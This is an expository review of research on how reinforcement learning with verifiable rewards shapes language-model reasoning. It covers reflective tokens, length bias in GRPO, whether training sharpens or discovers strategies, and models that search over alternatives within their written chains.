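Borrowing the trained model's tokens at every point of disagreement, rather than only at the opening, added another 5.2 percentage points. To test whether this additional gain came simply from not sampling at those points, the researchers also started with "Alright" and then used the base model's own most likely token wherever the models disagreed. That scored 14.7%, so most of the additional gain depended on the trained model's choices.

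The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model. In one successful response, the borrowed "Wait" came just after a total of 809 and led to a check for double counting. It would be natural to conclude that "Wait" causes the improvement, so the researchers tried inserting it by rule:

| Base model with | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| No change | 10.0% |
| "Wait" after a formula, where it was about to write a heading | 4.5% |
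| "Wait" whenever it was among the five most likely tokens | 6.3% |
| "Alright" at the start, then forced "Wait" | 0.3% |
| The trained model's choices at points of disagreement | 18.4% |

Using "Wait" more often made the base model worse, probably because it interrupted reasoning that was going well. Reflective words were also a small part of what the trained model contributed. In 38 successful responses to problems the base model had failed every time, about 75% of the tokens borrowed from the trained model were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6% were openings, pauses or the start of words such as "recheck".

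Zhang and colleagues suggest that training may have improved the model's ability to detect errors in its reasoning. They haven't tested this directly, and their negative result covers only fixed rules. A better test would keep only the trained model's choices of reflective words and compare the result with a rule that inserts the same number elsewhere.

Their findings fit earlier work on high-entropy tokens, positions where the model is undecided about what to write. Entropy is defined as

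$$H=-\sum_v p_v\ln p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while a split of 99% to 1% gives only 0.06. As Zhang and colleagues recount, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that RLVR concentrates its changes on a small set of high-entropy tokens. Meng and colleagues (2026) then recovered most of a trained model's accuracy by substituting its tokens at a few such positions.

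It makes sense that the changes are concentrated where the model is uncertain. A training update barely affects a token that is almost certain, but a small one can reverse the order of two equally likely tokens. If one of those tokens starts a check and the other a conclusion, the rest of the chain may be quite different. The base model's confidence helps locate these positions, but it can't be used to determine which token to choose there.

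### Habits that stay without helping

Rewarding correct answers creates no pressure to remove a step that doesn't affect whether the answer is correct. Suppose a model always lists the known quantities before solving a problem. Early in training, the list may help it succeed, so the reward reinforces the habit. Later, the model may learn to solve the same problems without the list. Chains with and without it are then equally likely to be correct, so the reward neither strengthens nor weakens the habit.

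Some researchers call such leftovers "vestigial reasoning", by analogy with organs that have lost their function. Informal evidence comes from a loan-approval task in which a model had to discover a hidden rule by trial and error. After training, the model usually made the same decisions even when the experimenters prevented it from writing a chain of thought. Its accuracy fell only slightly, so most of the written reasoning had become unnecessary for that task. The task was very simple, so the result may not carry over to long mathematical problems.

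Common versions of GRPO encourage some unnecessary text because they divide by answer length. If two wrong answers have the same advantage but one has 1,000 tokens and the other 10,000, each token in the longer answer receives a tenth as much penalty as each token in the shorter one. Liu and colleagues showed that this division favours longer answers when they are wrong and shorter answers when they are correct.

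Qwen2.5-1.5B trained with ordinary GRPO kept producing longer responses even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. Dr. GRPO, a corrected version that removes the division by length, stopped this growth and made wrong answers much shorter without reducing accuracy. Length still rose with reward early in training, so the bias from dividing by length explains only part of the growth. This bias may also have contributed to R1-Zero's long chains of thought, but these experiments used much smaller models.

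Rewarding longer responses doesn't necessarily improve a model's reasoning. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes an attempt to encourage better reasoning this way, in which responses grew substantially longer but accuracy barely changed.

Large models also write more than they need to. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the journal version of DeepSeek's report, acknowledge that R1 still overthinks simple questions. Duo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeRLVR*, give an example from another model asked to convert the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates. It soon found and checked the correct answer, (3, π/2), but then considered two other angles, a negative radius and whether to use degrees, most of which the question had already ruled out.

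Developers can penalise length directly, but Duo and colleagues note that this often lowers accuracy, because the model also cuts steps that it needs. Their alternative is to train the model to judge solutions before training it to write them. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had already imitated long reasoning chains. For 145 steps, it learned to label finished solutions as correct or incorrect, and for the next 105 it went through ordinary RLVR. A comparison model had 250 steps of ordinary RLVR. The table shows averages over five mathematics tests:

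| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 74.0% | 22,600 |
| Then ordinary RLVR | 76.1% | 23,400 |
| Then judging only | 75.9% | 22,400 |
| Then judging, followed by RLVR | 79.8% | 14,800 |
| Then both mixed, followed by RLVR | 79.7% | 16,400 |

Judging first raised accuracy by 3.7 points over ordinary RLVR and shortened responses by 37%. (The paper's figure of 42% averages the reductions on the individual tests.) Mixing the two tasks worked almost as well in mathematics, but did worse on tests of coding and following instructions. Judging first lengthened responses by 22% on logic puzzles and 12% on precise instructions, perhaps because those tasks need more explicit checks. Accuracy rose on both.

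Ordinary RLVR added only about 800 tokens to responses that already averaged 22,600. So in this experiment, most of the excess length came from the chains the model had imitated, and rewarding correct answers did not remove it.

During the final stage, words such as "but", "however" and "wait" became less common while accuracy improved, whereas they had become more common in R1-Zero. Duo and colleagues believe that the model had begun to reject bad approaches internally instead of writing them out. The word counts are consistent with that, but they would also have fallen if the model had stopped making unnecessary checks.

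## Can training produce strategies the starting model lacked?

Training can produce new strategies in small, controlled tasks, where reinforcement learning has built procedures that the starting model almost never produced. On ordinary mathematics benchmarks, most of the measured gain comes from sharpening, which raises the probability of good answers that the starting model could already produce. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a long series of familiar steps can be so improbable that the starting model would never write it in practice.

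### When the starting model catches up

The case for sharpening rests mainly on pass@k. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared starting models with their RLVR-trained versions on this measure, using models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and tests covering mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and generally overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

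One of their runs shows how this develops. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

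After training, the model was far more reliable on its first attempt, but it solved a smaller share of problems within 256 attempts, even among the problems it had trained on. Similarly, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 at least once, while a version trained by RLVR solved 19, all of them among the 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR helps models find existing lines of reasoning more efficiently but doesn't add new ones.

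By contrast, a Qwen model trained to imitate chains from R1, a stronger model, outperformed its starting model at every number of attempts. Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*. They drew 256 samples per problem and counted chains with similar text as one. On problems from the AMC 2023 competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote an average of 15.1 distinct correct chains and 52.3 distinct wrong ones. Reinforcement learning reduced these averages to 8.0 and 21.0. Imitating R1 instead raised the average for correct chains to 26.4 and lowered the average for wrong ones to 36.1.

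Reinforcement learning removed many incorrect reasoning chains and some correct ones, so the model can lose the ability to solve problems that had only a few correct chains. However, the grouping of chains compares short runs of characters, so two wordings of one method may count as different chains.

### From shared problems to shared strategies

The catch-up is well documented for these models, but it doesn't follow that the trained models use no new strategies.

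Some of the starting model's successes could be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning chains for problems that the starting model solved less than 5% of the time. At least one chain was valid for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and five of six on AIME 2024. The starting model also caught up on code, where passing every test by luck is very unlikely. Guessing therefore can't explain all of its successes, but the hand checks covered few hard problems. When Wen, Liu and colleagues counted a correct answer only if the reasoning was also sound, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME at 1,024 samples.

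A bigger difficulty is that pass@k counts problems, and two models can solve the same problem in different ways. Yue and colleagues addressed this with perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

Perplexity equals 1 if the model is certain of every token and rises as the tokens become less likely. The trained model's reasoning chains had about the same perplexity under the starting model as the starting model's own more typical chains.

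However, this test covered only two problems, and an average over tokens can hide a rare choice. Suppose a 1,000-token chain depends on one decision that the starting model makes once in 10,000 tries. That decision raises the chain's perplexity by less than 1%, so its perplexity would still look ordinary.

The tests also left little room for improvement. The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, solved 96.2% of MATH-500 within 256 attempts, so training could add at most 19 of the 500 problems. The run in the table lasted 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually overtake the starting model.

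### Possible, but never sampled

Another, more theoretical argument for sharpening is that reinforcement learning can't reinforce an output outside the model's support, the set of outputs to which the model gives a probability above zero.

This is true but rules out almost nothing, because that set includes practically every text. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore ask whether a correct answer is likely enough to appear within the allowed number of tries.

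A model that fails all 1,024 attempts at a problem could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence, so "unsolved" in these experiments means solved rarely, if at all.

Sampling settings can make it impossible for a model to choose some tokens. Yue and colleagues used a common setting called top-p, which at each position keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches 95%. If one token has a 99% chance, it is always chosen. A strategy that begins with an unlikely token can therefore be impossible to sample in a test but still appear during training, where developers often use less restrictive settings.

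Small probabilities also make sharpening hard to distinguish from discovery. A solution might need ten particular choices in a row, each of which the starting model makes 20% of the time. The model would then write the full solution about once in 10 million tries. If training raises the probability of each choice to 90%, the model writes it about 35% of the time. This is sharpening, because every choice was already common, but nobody would have seen the complete solution before training.

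### Longer training

Liu, Diao and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems that the starting model couldn't solve even with extensive sampling. They began with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained to imitate R1. To keep its answers varied, they modified GRPO's clipping, penalised drift from a frozen reference model and periodically replaced that reference with a newer one, so that the penalty didn't tie the model to its original behaviour. NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* reports that both pass@1 and pass@k kept improving in a later run of more than 3,000 steps across five domains.

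Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, then compared two ProRL models with their starting model problem by problem. They allowed thousands of attempts on most tests and up to 16,384 on some puzzles.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Only after training | Only before training | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |

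Some of this turnover is chance. If both models solve a problem once in 8,192 tries on average and get 8,192 tries each, it will look newly solved 23% of the time and newly lost just as often. But chance would affect gains and losses equally, so it doesn't explain why there were more than three times as many losses as gains.

The gains were mostly outside mathematics, which accounted for 9 of the 48 newly solved problems. On one hard graph-colouring task, training raised first-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but the starting and trained models both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On another graph-colouring task, with 20-vertex graphs, the ProRL v1 model kept its lead at every number of attempts tested. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30%, compared with 40%.

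Longer training can also undo early gains. In a separate run on a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Wu and colleagues found that after 30 steps, the model had newly solved 13 olympiad problems but no longer solved 22 others. After 300 steps, those counts were 5 and 61.

The evidence from ProRL suggests that training enabled the model to solve a few dozen new problems but left it unable to solve a larger number that it could solve before. It doesn't show whether the trained model used new strategies to solve the new ones, because Wu and colleagues counted correct answers and did not classify the methods.

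### Combining known skills

A model that can compute $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ may still fail at $f(g(x))$. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that reinforcement learning can teach the model to combine them, and that this is a new skill. Their strongest evidence is that after learning to combine operations in one task, the model could also do so in a second task where it had practised only the individual operations. They found no such transfer when they trained the model to predict the next token on the same data.

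Krishnamurthy and colleagues otherwise saw no new strategies appear in their modular-arithmetic setup, but they got a different result when they chained several problems together so that each answer fed into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems brought large gains if the imitation stage had included two-problem chains. It brought none if that stage had included only single problems, even though the model could solve each problem alone.

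One possible reason is that the training problems had at least three parts, so a model that could not yet combine two would almost never earn a reward. The pretrained model in Yuan and colleagues' study may also have learned from its pretraining text how to combine operations, an objection Abdulsalam and colleagues raise.

Other experiments agree that the training problems have to call for combination:

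- In *Composition-RL* (2026), researchers joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the second needed the first one's answer. After training on such pairs, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% after training without them. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78.4% and 58.5%.
- *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on two skills separately often scored above 69% on each but usually failed when a problem needed both. On problems that required a different kind of solution, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.
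- *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, while the reverse was less reliable.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, also studied Countdown, representing each solution as a tree. The tree for $(a+b)\times(c-d)$ splits evenly into two branches, while the tree for $a-(b\div(c+d))$ nests its operations on the right. What the models learned through reinforcement learning generalized to longer puzzles and to tree shapes absent from training. They mastered balanced trees first and stayed weak on trees that lean to the right, so a problem's difficulty depended on the shape of its solution as well as its length.

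### A task in which every step can be checked

To tell whether a strategy was new, Abdulsalam and colleagues built a task in which they controlled the pretraining and could check every step. It uses an invented grammar of 20 letters, each of which expands into one to three fixed strings. Contraction reverses an expansion. Suppose $b$ expands to $dff$, $c$ to $ae$ and $a$ to $bc$. Then $dffae$ contracts to $bae$, then to $bc$ and finally to $a$.

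In one experiment, researchers pretrained a small transformer from scratch on random expansions and contractions of strings, applying one grammar rule at each step. They then used GRPO to train it to contract a long string to a particular letter. The model earned a reward for ending on the right letter in the right format, whether or not each step obeyed the grammar.

The model could write at most 256 tokens. A solution that applies one rule at a time fits within this limit at level 1, is one step too long at level 2, and grows by another step with each further level. The training problems came from levels 1 to 3, and the test also included levels 4 and 5. With 1,024 attempts at each of 80 test problems, the starting model solved 14: ten at level 1, three at level 2, one at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at both level 4 and level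 5 within 16 attempts.

It did so by skipping steps, and the grammar let the researchers sort every step by type:

| Step | Example | Why it is valid |
|---|---|---|
| Single rule | $dff\to b$ | It is in the grammar |
| Macro | $bae\to a$ | It combines $ae\to c$ and then $bc\to a$ |
| Parallel | $dffae\to bc$ | It applies $dff\to b$ and $ae\to c$ at once |
| Spurious | $dfe\to a$ | It isn't |

The pretraining data contained only single rules, and during reinforcement learning the model first got better at using them. Macros began to increase after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single rules by about iteration 12,500. Parallel steps appeared later. By the end, most macros in the model's solutions were ones it had used at earlier checkpoints, so it had built up a stock of reusable shortcuts.

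Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then levelled off. It produced many shortcuts too, but most were invalid. GRPO kept invalid shortcuts rare, as expected from its rule.

The starting model's failures partly reflect the token limit. With more tokens, it might have solved some of the hardest problems one rule at a time. Training gave it a shorter procedure, but may not have enabled it to solve problems that it couldn't have solved before at any length.

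### How pretraining prepared the shortcuts

Abdulsalam and colleagues also varied how much the pretraining data favoured contractions by multiplying the weight of every available contraction by a number $\rho$. With three expansions and one contraction available, the chance of a contraction is 25% at $\rho=1$ and 57% at $\rho=4$. Higher values also make contractions more likely to follow one another.

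At low $\rho$, reinforcement learning never reliably produced macros or parallel steps. To test whether the number of contractions or their order caused this, the researchers made another dataset with about as many contractions as at $\rho=2$, but fewer in a row. A model pretrained on it behaved much like the one at $\rho=1$. The starting model therefore needed to have seen long runs of contractions, even though none of those runs contained a shortcut.

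A second experiment trained Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, to simplify logic circuits. The researchers replaced the names of operations such as "and" with meaningless tokens, then taught the model by imitation to remove one operation at a time. Next, they trained it using GRPO with a limit of 128 tokens. Before GRPO, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted the limit but rarely solved longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at the four harder levels within 16 attempts. All of these solutions used a valid shortcut, and exact algebra confirmed every step.

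Here ⊕ means "one or the other but not both", ∧ is "and", ∨ is "or" and ¬ is "not":

| Shortcut | Required during reinforcement learning | Circuits where the model used it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The imitation stage had not demonstrated any of the four shortcuts. The variable names changed from circuit to circuit, so the model had not simply memorised strings. The model also extended the idea behind the first two shortcuts to the third, which works the same way because the part in brackets always has the same value. It never found the fourth, which needs a different idea.

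### Formatting first, reasoning later

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for changes inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. They fitted one set of features to all 13 checkpoints of a GRPO run so that they could follow the same features throughout training.

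In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, about ten features changed substantially. The ones that grew stronger responded to things like arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the markers around a formula. The researchers then strengthened these features artificially in the starting model:

| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Used the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
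| Starting model with features strengthened | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After 600 steps of GRPO | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Most of the early gain therefore came from putting answers in a format that the answer check accepted. But training had levelled off only because its schedule shrank the updates. When Du and colleagues continued for 2,000 steps with updates of constant size, accuracy reached 40.8%, counting correct answers in any format, compared with 30.0% for the starting model in that evaluation. This suggests a real but modest improvement in reasoning.

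Another test used 29 GSM8K problems that a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong at temperature zero before reinforcement learning and right afterward. The starting model solved all 29 within 64 samples. This is clear evidence of sharpening, but the problems were easy for the starting model, which already got them right in 23.5% of single samples. The 2,000-step run used another model, and the researchers did not report whether its later gains included problems that its starting model could not solve.

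The grammar experiment and this one don't contradict each other, because Abdulsalam and colleagues chose problems that the starting model's usual method could not finish within the limit, whereas most of the 29 problems needed only a few more tries.

### What should count as new?

A strategy can usefully be counted as new if training makes it available with a practical amount of computation. Looking for new tokens or new combinations of tokens is less useful, because the vocabulary is fixed and almost every long chain is a new combination. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries, with chains of 5,000 tokens, generates about 50 million tokens for each correct answer. At a success rate of 50%, it generates about 10,000.

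Under this definition, researchers who claim a strategy is new have to state the number of attempts. The macros that solved the hardest grammar problems were new at 1,024 attempts, while the solutions to the 29 school problems were not new even at 64. Researchers also need to examine the reasoning chains, because a model may solve a problem for the first time just by executing an old method better.

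The composition and grammar experiments suggest that a model can discover a new strategy only if it has suitable building blocks and some problems are easy enough that its first attempts at combining those blocks earn reward. It also helps if the old method stops working. In the grammar, shortcuts became useful because the full solution no longer fitted.

Setlur and Kumar also expect sharpening when training uses short reasoning chains (below about 8,000 tokens), a narrow set of problems and rewards of only 0 or 1. Under those conditions, the easiest way for the model to earn more reward is to repeat a success it has already sampled, which makes its later samples less varied. In their earlier work, models trained with added progress rewards solved many problems that the starting model had missed in 256 attempts, while models trained with outcome rewards alone rarely did.

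Some researchers expect training to produce new strategies when a model is better at checking answers than at producing them, because it can then chain attempts and checks together. Suppose each attempt succeeds 10% of the time and the model always recognises a correct answer. If it tries again after half its failures, it eventually succeeds on 18% of problems. If it tries again after 95% of them, it succeeds on 69%, often through a series of attempts that the starting model would hardly ever have written.

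The grammar experiment doesn't fit all of these conditions, because its rewards were 0 or 1 and its chains were very short. A tight length limit prevents a model from discovering strategies that need more text, but it can also force the model to find a shorter strategy.

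## Can a model learn to search over alternatives in its written chain?

In small puzzles, models trained on text that includes dead ends can learn to propose options, drop bad ones and go back. In one experiment, they solved twice as many puzzles as models trained on solutions without them. General reasoning models make the same moves in their chains, but they often repeat themselves, return to steps they have already rejected, or look ahead without using what they find.

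### The parts of a search

A search needs candidates for the next step, a way to judge how promising each one is, and a rule for whether to continue from a candidate or go back to an earlier point. Partial solutions form a tree, with the problem at the root and a branch for each possible step. An ordinary reasoning chain follows a single path down this tree.

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24, using each number once. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). A player who starts with 4 + 9 = 13 has 10, 13 and 13 left, which can't make 24, so the attempt has failed after one step.

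Early systems left the steering to an outside program. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, had GPT-4 propose several next operations, then rate the numbers that each one left as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" to turn into 24. The program kept the five best candidates, asked GPT-4 to extend them, and repeated this for three steps. GPT-4 itself had no extra training. These are the results on 100 fairly hard games:

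| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| One reasoning chain | 4% |
| Most common answer among 100 chains | 9% |
| At least one of 100 chains correct | 49% |
| Tree search, keeping one candidate per step | 45% |
| Tree search, keeping five candidates per step | 74% |

About 60% of the single chains failed at the first operation, which explains why comparing several first steps helps. The 49% baseline is the fairest comparison because it also allows many tries. Yao and colleagues found that the tree search needed fewer tries, but they counted each complete chain and each partial solution in the tree as one try. Each partial solution also took separate requests to propose and rate, so their count doesn't show which method used less computation.

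### Failed branches in a single text

The same search can take place within one chain, without an outside program. Here is an invented example:

| What the model writes | Part of the search |
|---|---|
| 4 + 9 = 13, leaving 10, 13 and 13 | Candidate |
| These don't seem to make 24 | Judgement |
| Back to 4, 9, 10 and 13 | Return |
| 13 − 9 = 4, leaving 4, 4 and 10 | Candidate |
| 4 + 4 = 8, but 8 and 10 can't make 24 | Candidate and judgement |
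| Back to 4, 4 and 10 | Return |
| 10 − 4 = 6, and 4 × 6 = 24 | Solution |

In written search, a model explores alternatives within its own written chain. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* that a model needs only two further abilities to carry out any tree search this way: abandoning an attempt before the end and resuming from any point it has already visited. They expect written search to be more efficient than search run by an outside program because the model can see everything it has tried. Training can also change how the model searches, whereas a fixed program's search rule stays the same.

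### Training on dead ends

Most text that models learn from contains finished solutions without the failed attempts that preceded them. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) used the number puzzle Countdown to test whether this omission matters. They wrote 12 simple search programs, ran them on 500,000 puzzles and recorded each search as text, including the dead ends. Only 57% of the searches found a solution. In one record, the program wrote out 30 partial results before finding a three-step solution.

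They then trained a 250-million-parameter transformer from scratch on these records, and a second model on the shortest correct solution to each of the 500,000 puzzles. On new puzzles, the model trained on searches solved 51.3% and the model trained on shortest solutions solved 25.7%, even though the first model's training data contained far fewer correct solutions. The search programs did slightly better on average, but they had exact arithmetic built in. The model had to do the arithmetic itself and made about two mistakes per search.

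After the initial training, three rounds of rejection fine-tuning, each with 100,000 correct searches, added about 5 points. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct and short searches added about 6 points. Both feedback methods reduced arithmetic errors and the number of partial results the model visited before it found a solution.

The tuned models also solved about 4% of 10,000 puzzles that none of the 12 programs had solved. This is weak evidence of a new search strategy, because a model that mixes two of the programs' methods could solve some puzzles that neither method solves alone. The reinforcement-learning model did visit different partial results than the programs. But the training text never included the programs' estimates of how promising an option was, so researchers can't tell from the chain how the model evaluates its options.

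A follow-up, *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), repairs the model's failed searches and trains on them. It inserts the correct next step at a point where the model missed it, deletes what follows and lets the model continue from there. A model that has learned to search would be unlikely to write a clean solution. The repaired search is much closer to what it would write, which makes it easier to learn from.

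### From puzzles to mathematics

Xiang and colleagues argue that the same gap exists in mathematics. They use the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks about a line that rotates around one point of a set until it hits another. The published solution takes a few sentences, but only a handful of the more than 600 contestants found it, mostly by experimenting with diagrams. The solution begins with a line that splits the points into two roughly equal groups, and the reason for that choice becomes clear only later. In their notation, the real process is

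$$q\to z_1\to\dots\to z_K\to(s_1,\dots,s_n,a)$$

where $q$ is the question, $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the steps of the published solution and $a$ is the answer. The exploration, $z_1$ to $z_K$, is missing from textbooks. They call it the "Meta Chain-of-Thought" and propose to train models to write it, first by imitating recorded searches and then by reinforcement learning.

They had not yet trained such a model at scale, and their small experiment gave modest results. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems, each followed by up to seven wrong solutions and then a correct one. The model learned to write more solutions for harder problems, averaging 2.5 on the easiest level and 5.8 on the hardest, but its accuracy was only 2% higher than the original model's. They attribute this to the small training set and to the starting model's earlier reinforcement learning, since ordinary imitation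 training made that model worse.

Xiang and colleagues also describe a more encouraging result by Ye and colleagues, who inserted wrong steps into training solutions, each followed by a marker for going back and the correct step. With wrong steps inserted at a rate of 50%, the accuracy of a model with only 124 million parameters rose from 78% to 94% on hard problems.

In *Satori* (2025), Shen, Zeng and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on problems from two open collections, OpenMathInstruct-2 and NuminaMath. A short imitation stage taught the model a format with markers for continuing, checking its work and trying another approach. In the much longer reinforcement learning stage that followed, some attempts started partway through earlier ones, including failed ones, to train the model to recover from mistakes.

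Satori achieved the best mathematics results of any model its size at the time, and it also did well on other kinds of task. The benchmark ranking alone is weak evidence about search, because its starting model, Qwen2.5-Math, already wrote reflective remarks before any such training and had probably seen some of the test problems. Shen and colleagues also ran a more useful comparison, in which they trained the same starting model with similar reinforcement learning but ordinary chains. That model did worse on average.

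### Tree search as a training tool

Tree search can also generate the training signal for a model that will later write ordinary chains, as in *TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025). While the model writes an answer, the system finds tokens where the model is uncertain and has it write alternative continuations from there. The system scores each finished branch by checking its answer. A step's value is the share of branches below it that end correctly. The step's reward depends on how far that value exceeds both the previous step's value and the average for the whole tree.

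Suppose 4 of a tree's 16 branches are correct, so the whole tree has a value of 0.25. All four pass through a step with 8 branches below it, which gives that step a value of 0.50. Three of them also pass through the next step, which has 4 branches below it and therefore a value of 0.75. That is 0.25 above the previous step and 0.50 above the whole tree. This provides a process reward without a trained step scorer that the model could exploit.

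*Language Models as Implicit Tree Search* (ICML 2025) trains a second language model alongside DPO, with a loss designed to make the second model's choices approach those of a search like the one in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. The method builds no search tree and needs no separate reward model or value network. It did better than other versions of DPO on human preferences, and better than language models with explicit tree search on mathematics and planning. The equivalence with AlphaZero holds only in the limit, and how close a trained model is to that limit can't be judged from its accuracy.

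DeepSeek tried explicit tree search while developing R1 and gave it up. Its method was Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly follows a path down the tree, balances promising branches against neglected ones, and updates its estimates from the results. A value network guided the search, and DeepSeek planned to improve both the model and the value network by training them on the solutions found. Its report on R1 describes two obstacles:

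- A chess position offers a few dozen legal moves, while a language model chooses from more than 100,000 tokens at every position. DeepSeek limited how many branches could grow from each point, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions.
- The value network guides every step, so its errors directly lower the quality of the text. DeepSeek found it hard to train a network that could judge partial solutions precisely, and without one the model did not keep improving.

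DeepSeek still found that tree search could improve answers at test time with a good value network, but had difficulty using the search to train ever better models. Tree search is also expensive. Xiang and colleagues estimated the value of each partial solution by having Gemini 1.5 Pro finish it 128 times, and the tree for one mathematics problem took up to 20 million tokens and cost about $100.

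### The argument over o1

When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, it published only a few full chains, and many researchers suspected that o1 used a tree search to produce its answers. Xiang and colleagues compared one published chain with searches they had generated for the same problem. The o1 chain jumped between ideas, returned to the same points and repeated derivations, much like their Monte Carlo tree searches. They suspected that OpenAI had used recorded searches as training data, but did not claim that o1 ran a tree search while answering.

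Lambert argued in December 2024 that even this was unnecessary. He thought that o1 writes one long chain, and that large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable answers is enough to explain why it goes back and tries again. R1-Zero's results supported this view a month later, because its chains showed similar behaviour although DeepSeek had used no recorded searches. These results don't establish what OpenAI did, but they mean a chain that looks like a search is poor evidence that a search program was used, during training or afterwards.

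The other models Xiang and colleagues examined behaved differently on this problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking backtracked less, and when it did, it usually returned to the beginning. It solved the problem correctly and then solved it again from scratch. This is closer to repeated sampling within one text than to exploring a tree.

### When failed attempts are worth keeping

A failed attempt is useful only if it changes what the model tries next. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) work out when keeping failed attempts in the chain works better than starting afresh each time. This depends on whether the model can find the earliest wrong step.

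Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, each with two equally likely options, only one of which is right. An independent attempt succeeds about once in a million tries. If the model can identify the first wrong step after each failure and avoid it afterwards, it needs at most 21 attempts, because each failure lets it correct one more step. But if it can recognise only that the last step was wrong, then after a mistake at step 1 it must rule out more than 500,000 endings before it reconsiders that step.

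In the general version, a model that reflects on a failed attempt marks one step as wrong. The score of that step (its log-probability before rescaling) then falls:

$$\ell(a)=\ell_0(a)-\eta\,c(a)$$

Here $\ell_0(a)$ is the original score of step $a$, $c(a)$ is the number of times the model has marked it, and $\eta$ is the size of the drop. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of attempts needed is at most about

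$$nWm+\frac{nW}{p\,\eta}\log\frac{1}{\gamma}+\frac{1}{p^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

for a problem with $n$ steps and $W$ options at each. The model finds the earliest wrong step with probability at least $p$ once that step has appeared in $m$ failed attempts. The starting model gives a correct next step a probability of at least $\gamma$, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. The bound grows in proportion to $n$, whereas the number of independent attempts can grow exponentially with $n$. If the model marks a step that comes too late, the cost grows exponentially with the delay.

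Wolf and colleagues also analyse a simplified version of RLVR, in which each stage of training adds one more attempt to the chain. The best way to add an attempt is the same score reduction, with $\eta=\ln(p/(1-p))$. If the marks are right 80% of the time ($p=0.8$), each mark should divide a step's odds by 4. A wrong step that starts with a 90% probability would fall to 36% after two marks. This is one reason rewarding correct answers could favour search, but real training adjusts the whole chain at once and needn't follow these stages.

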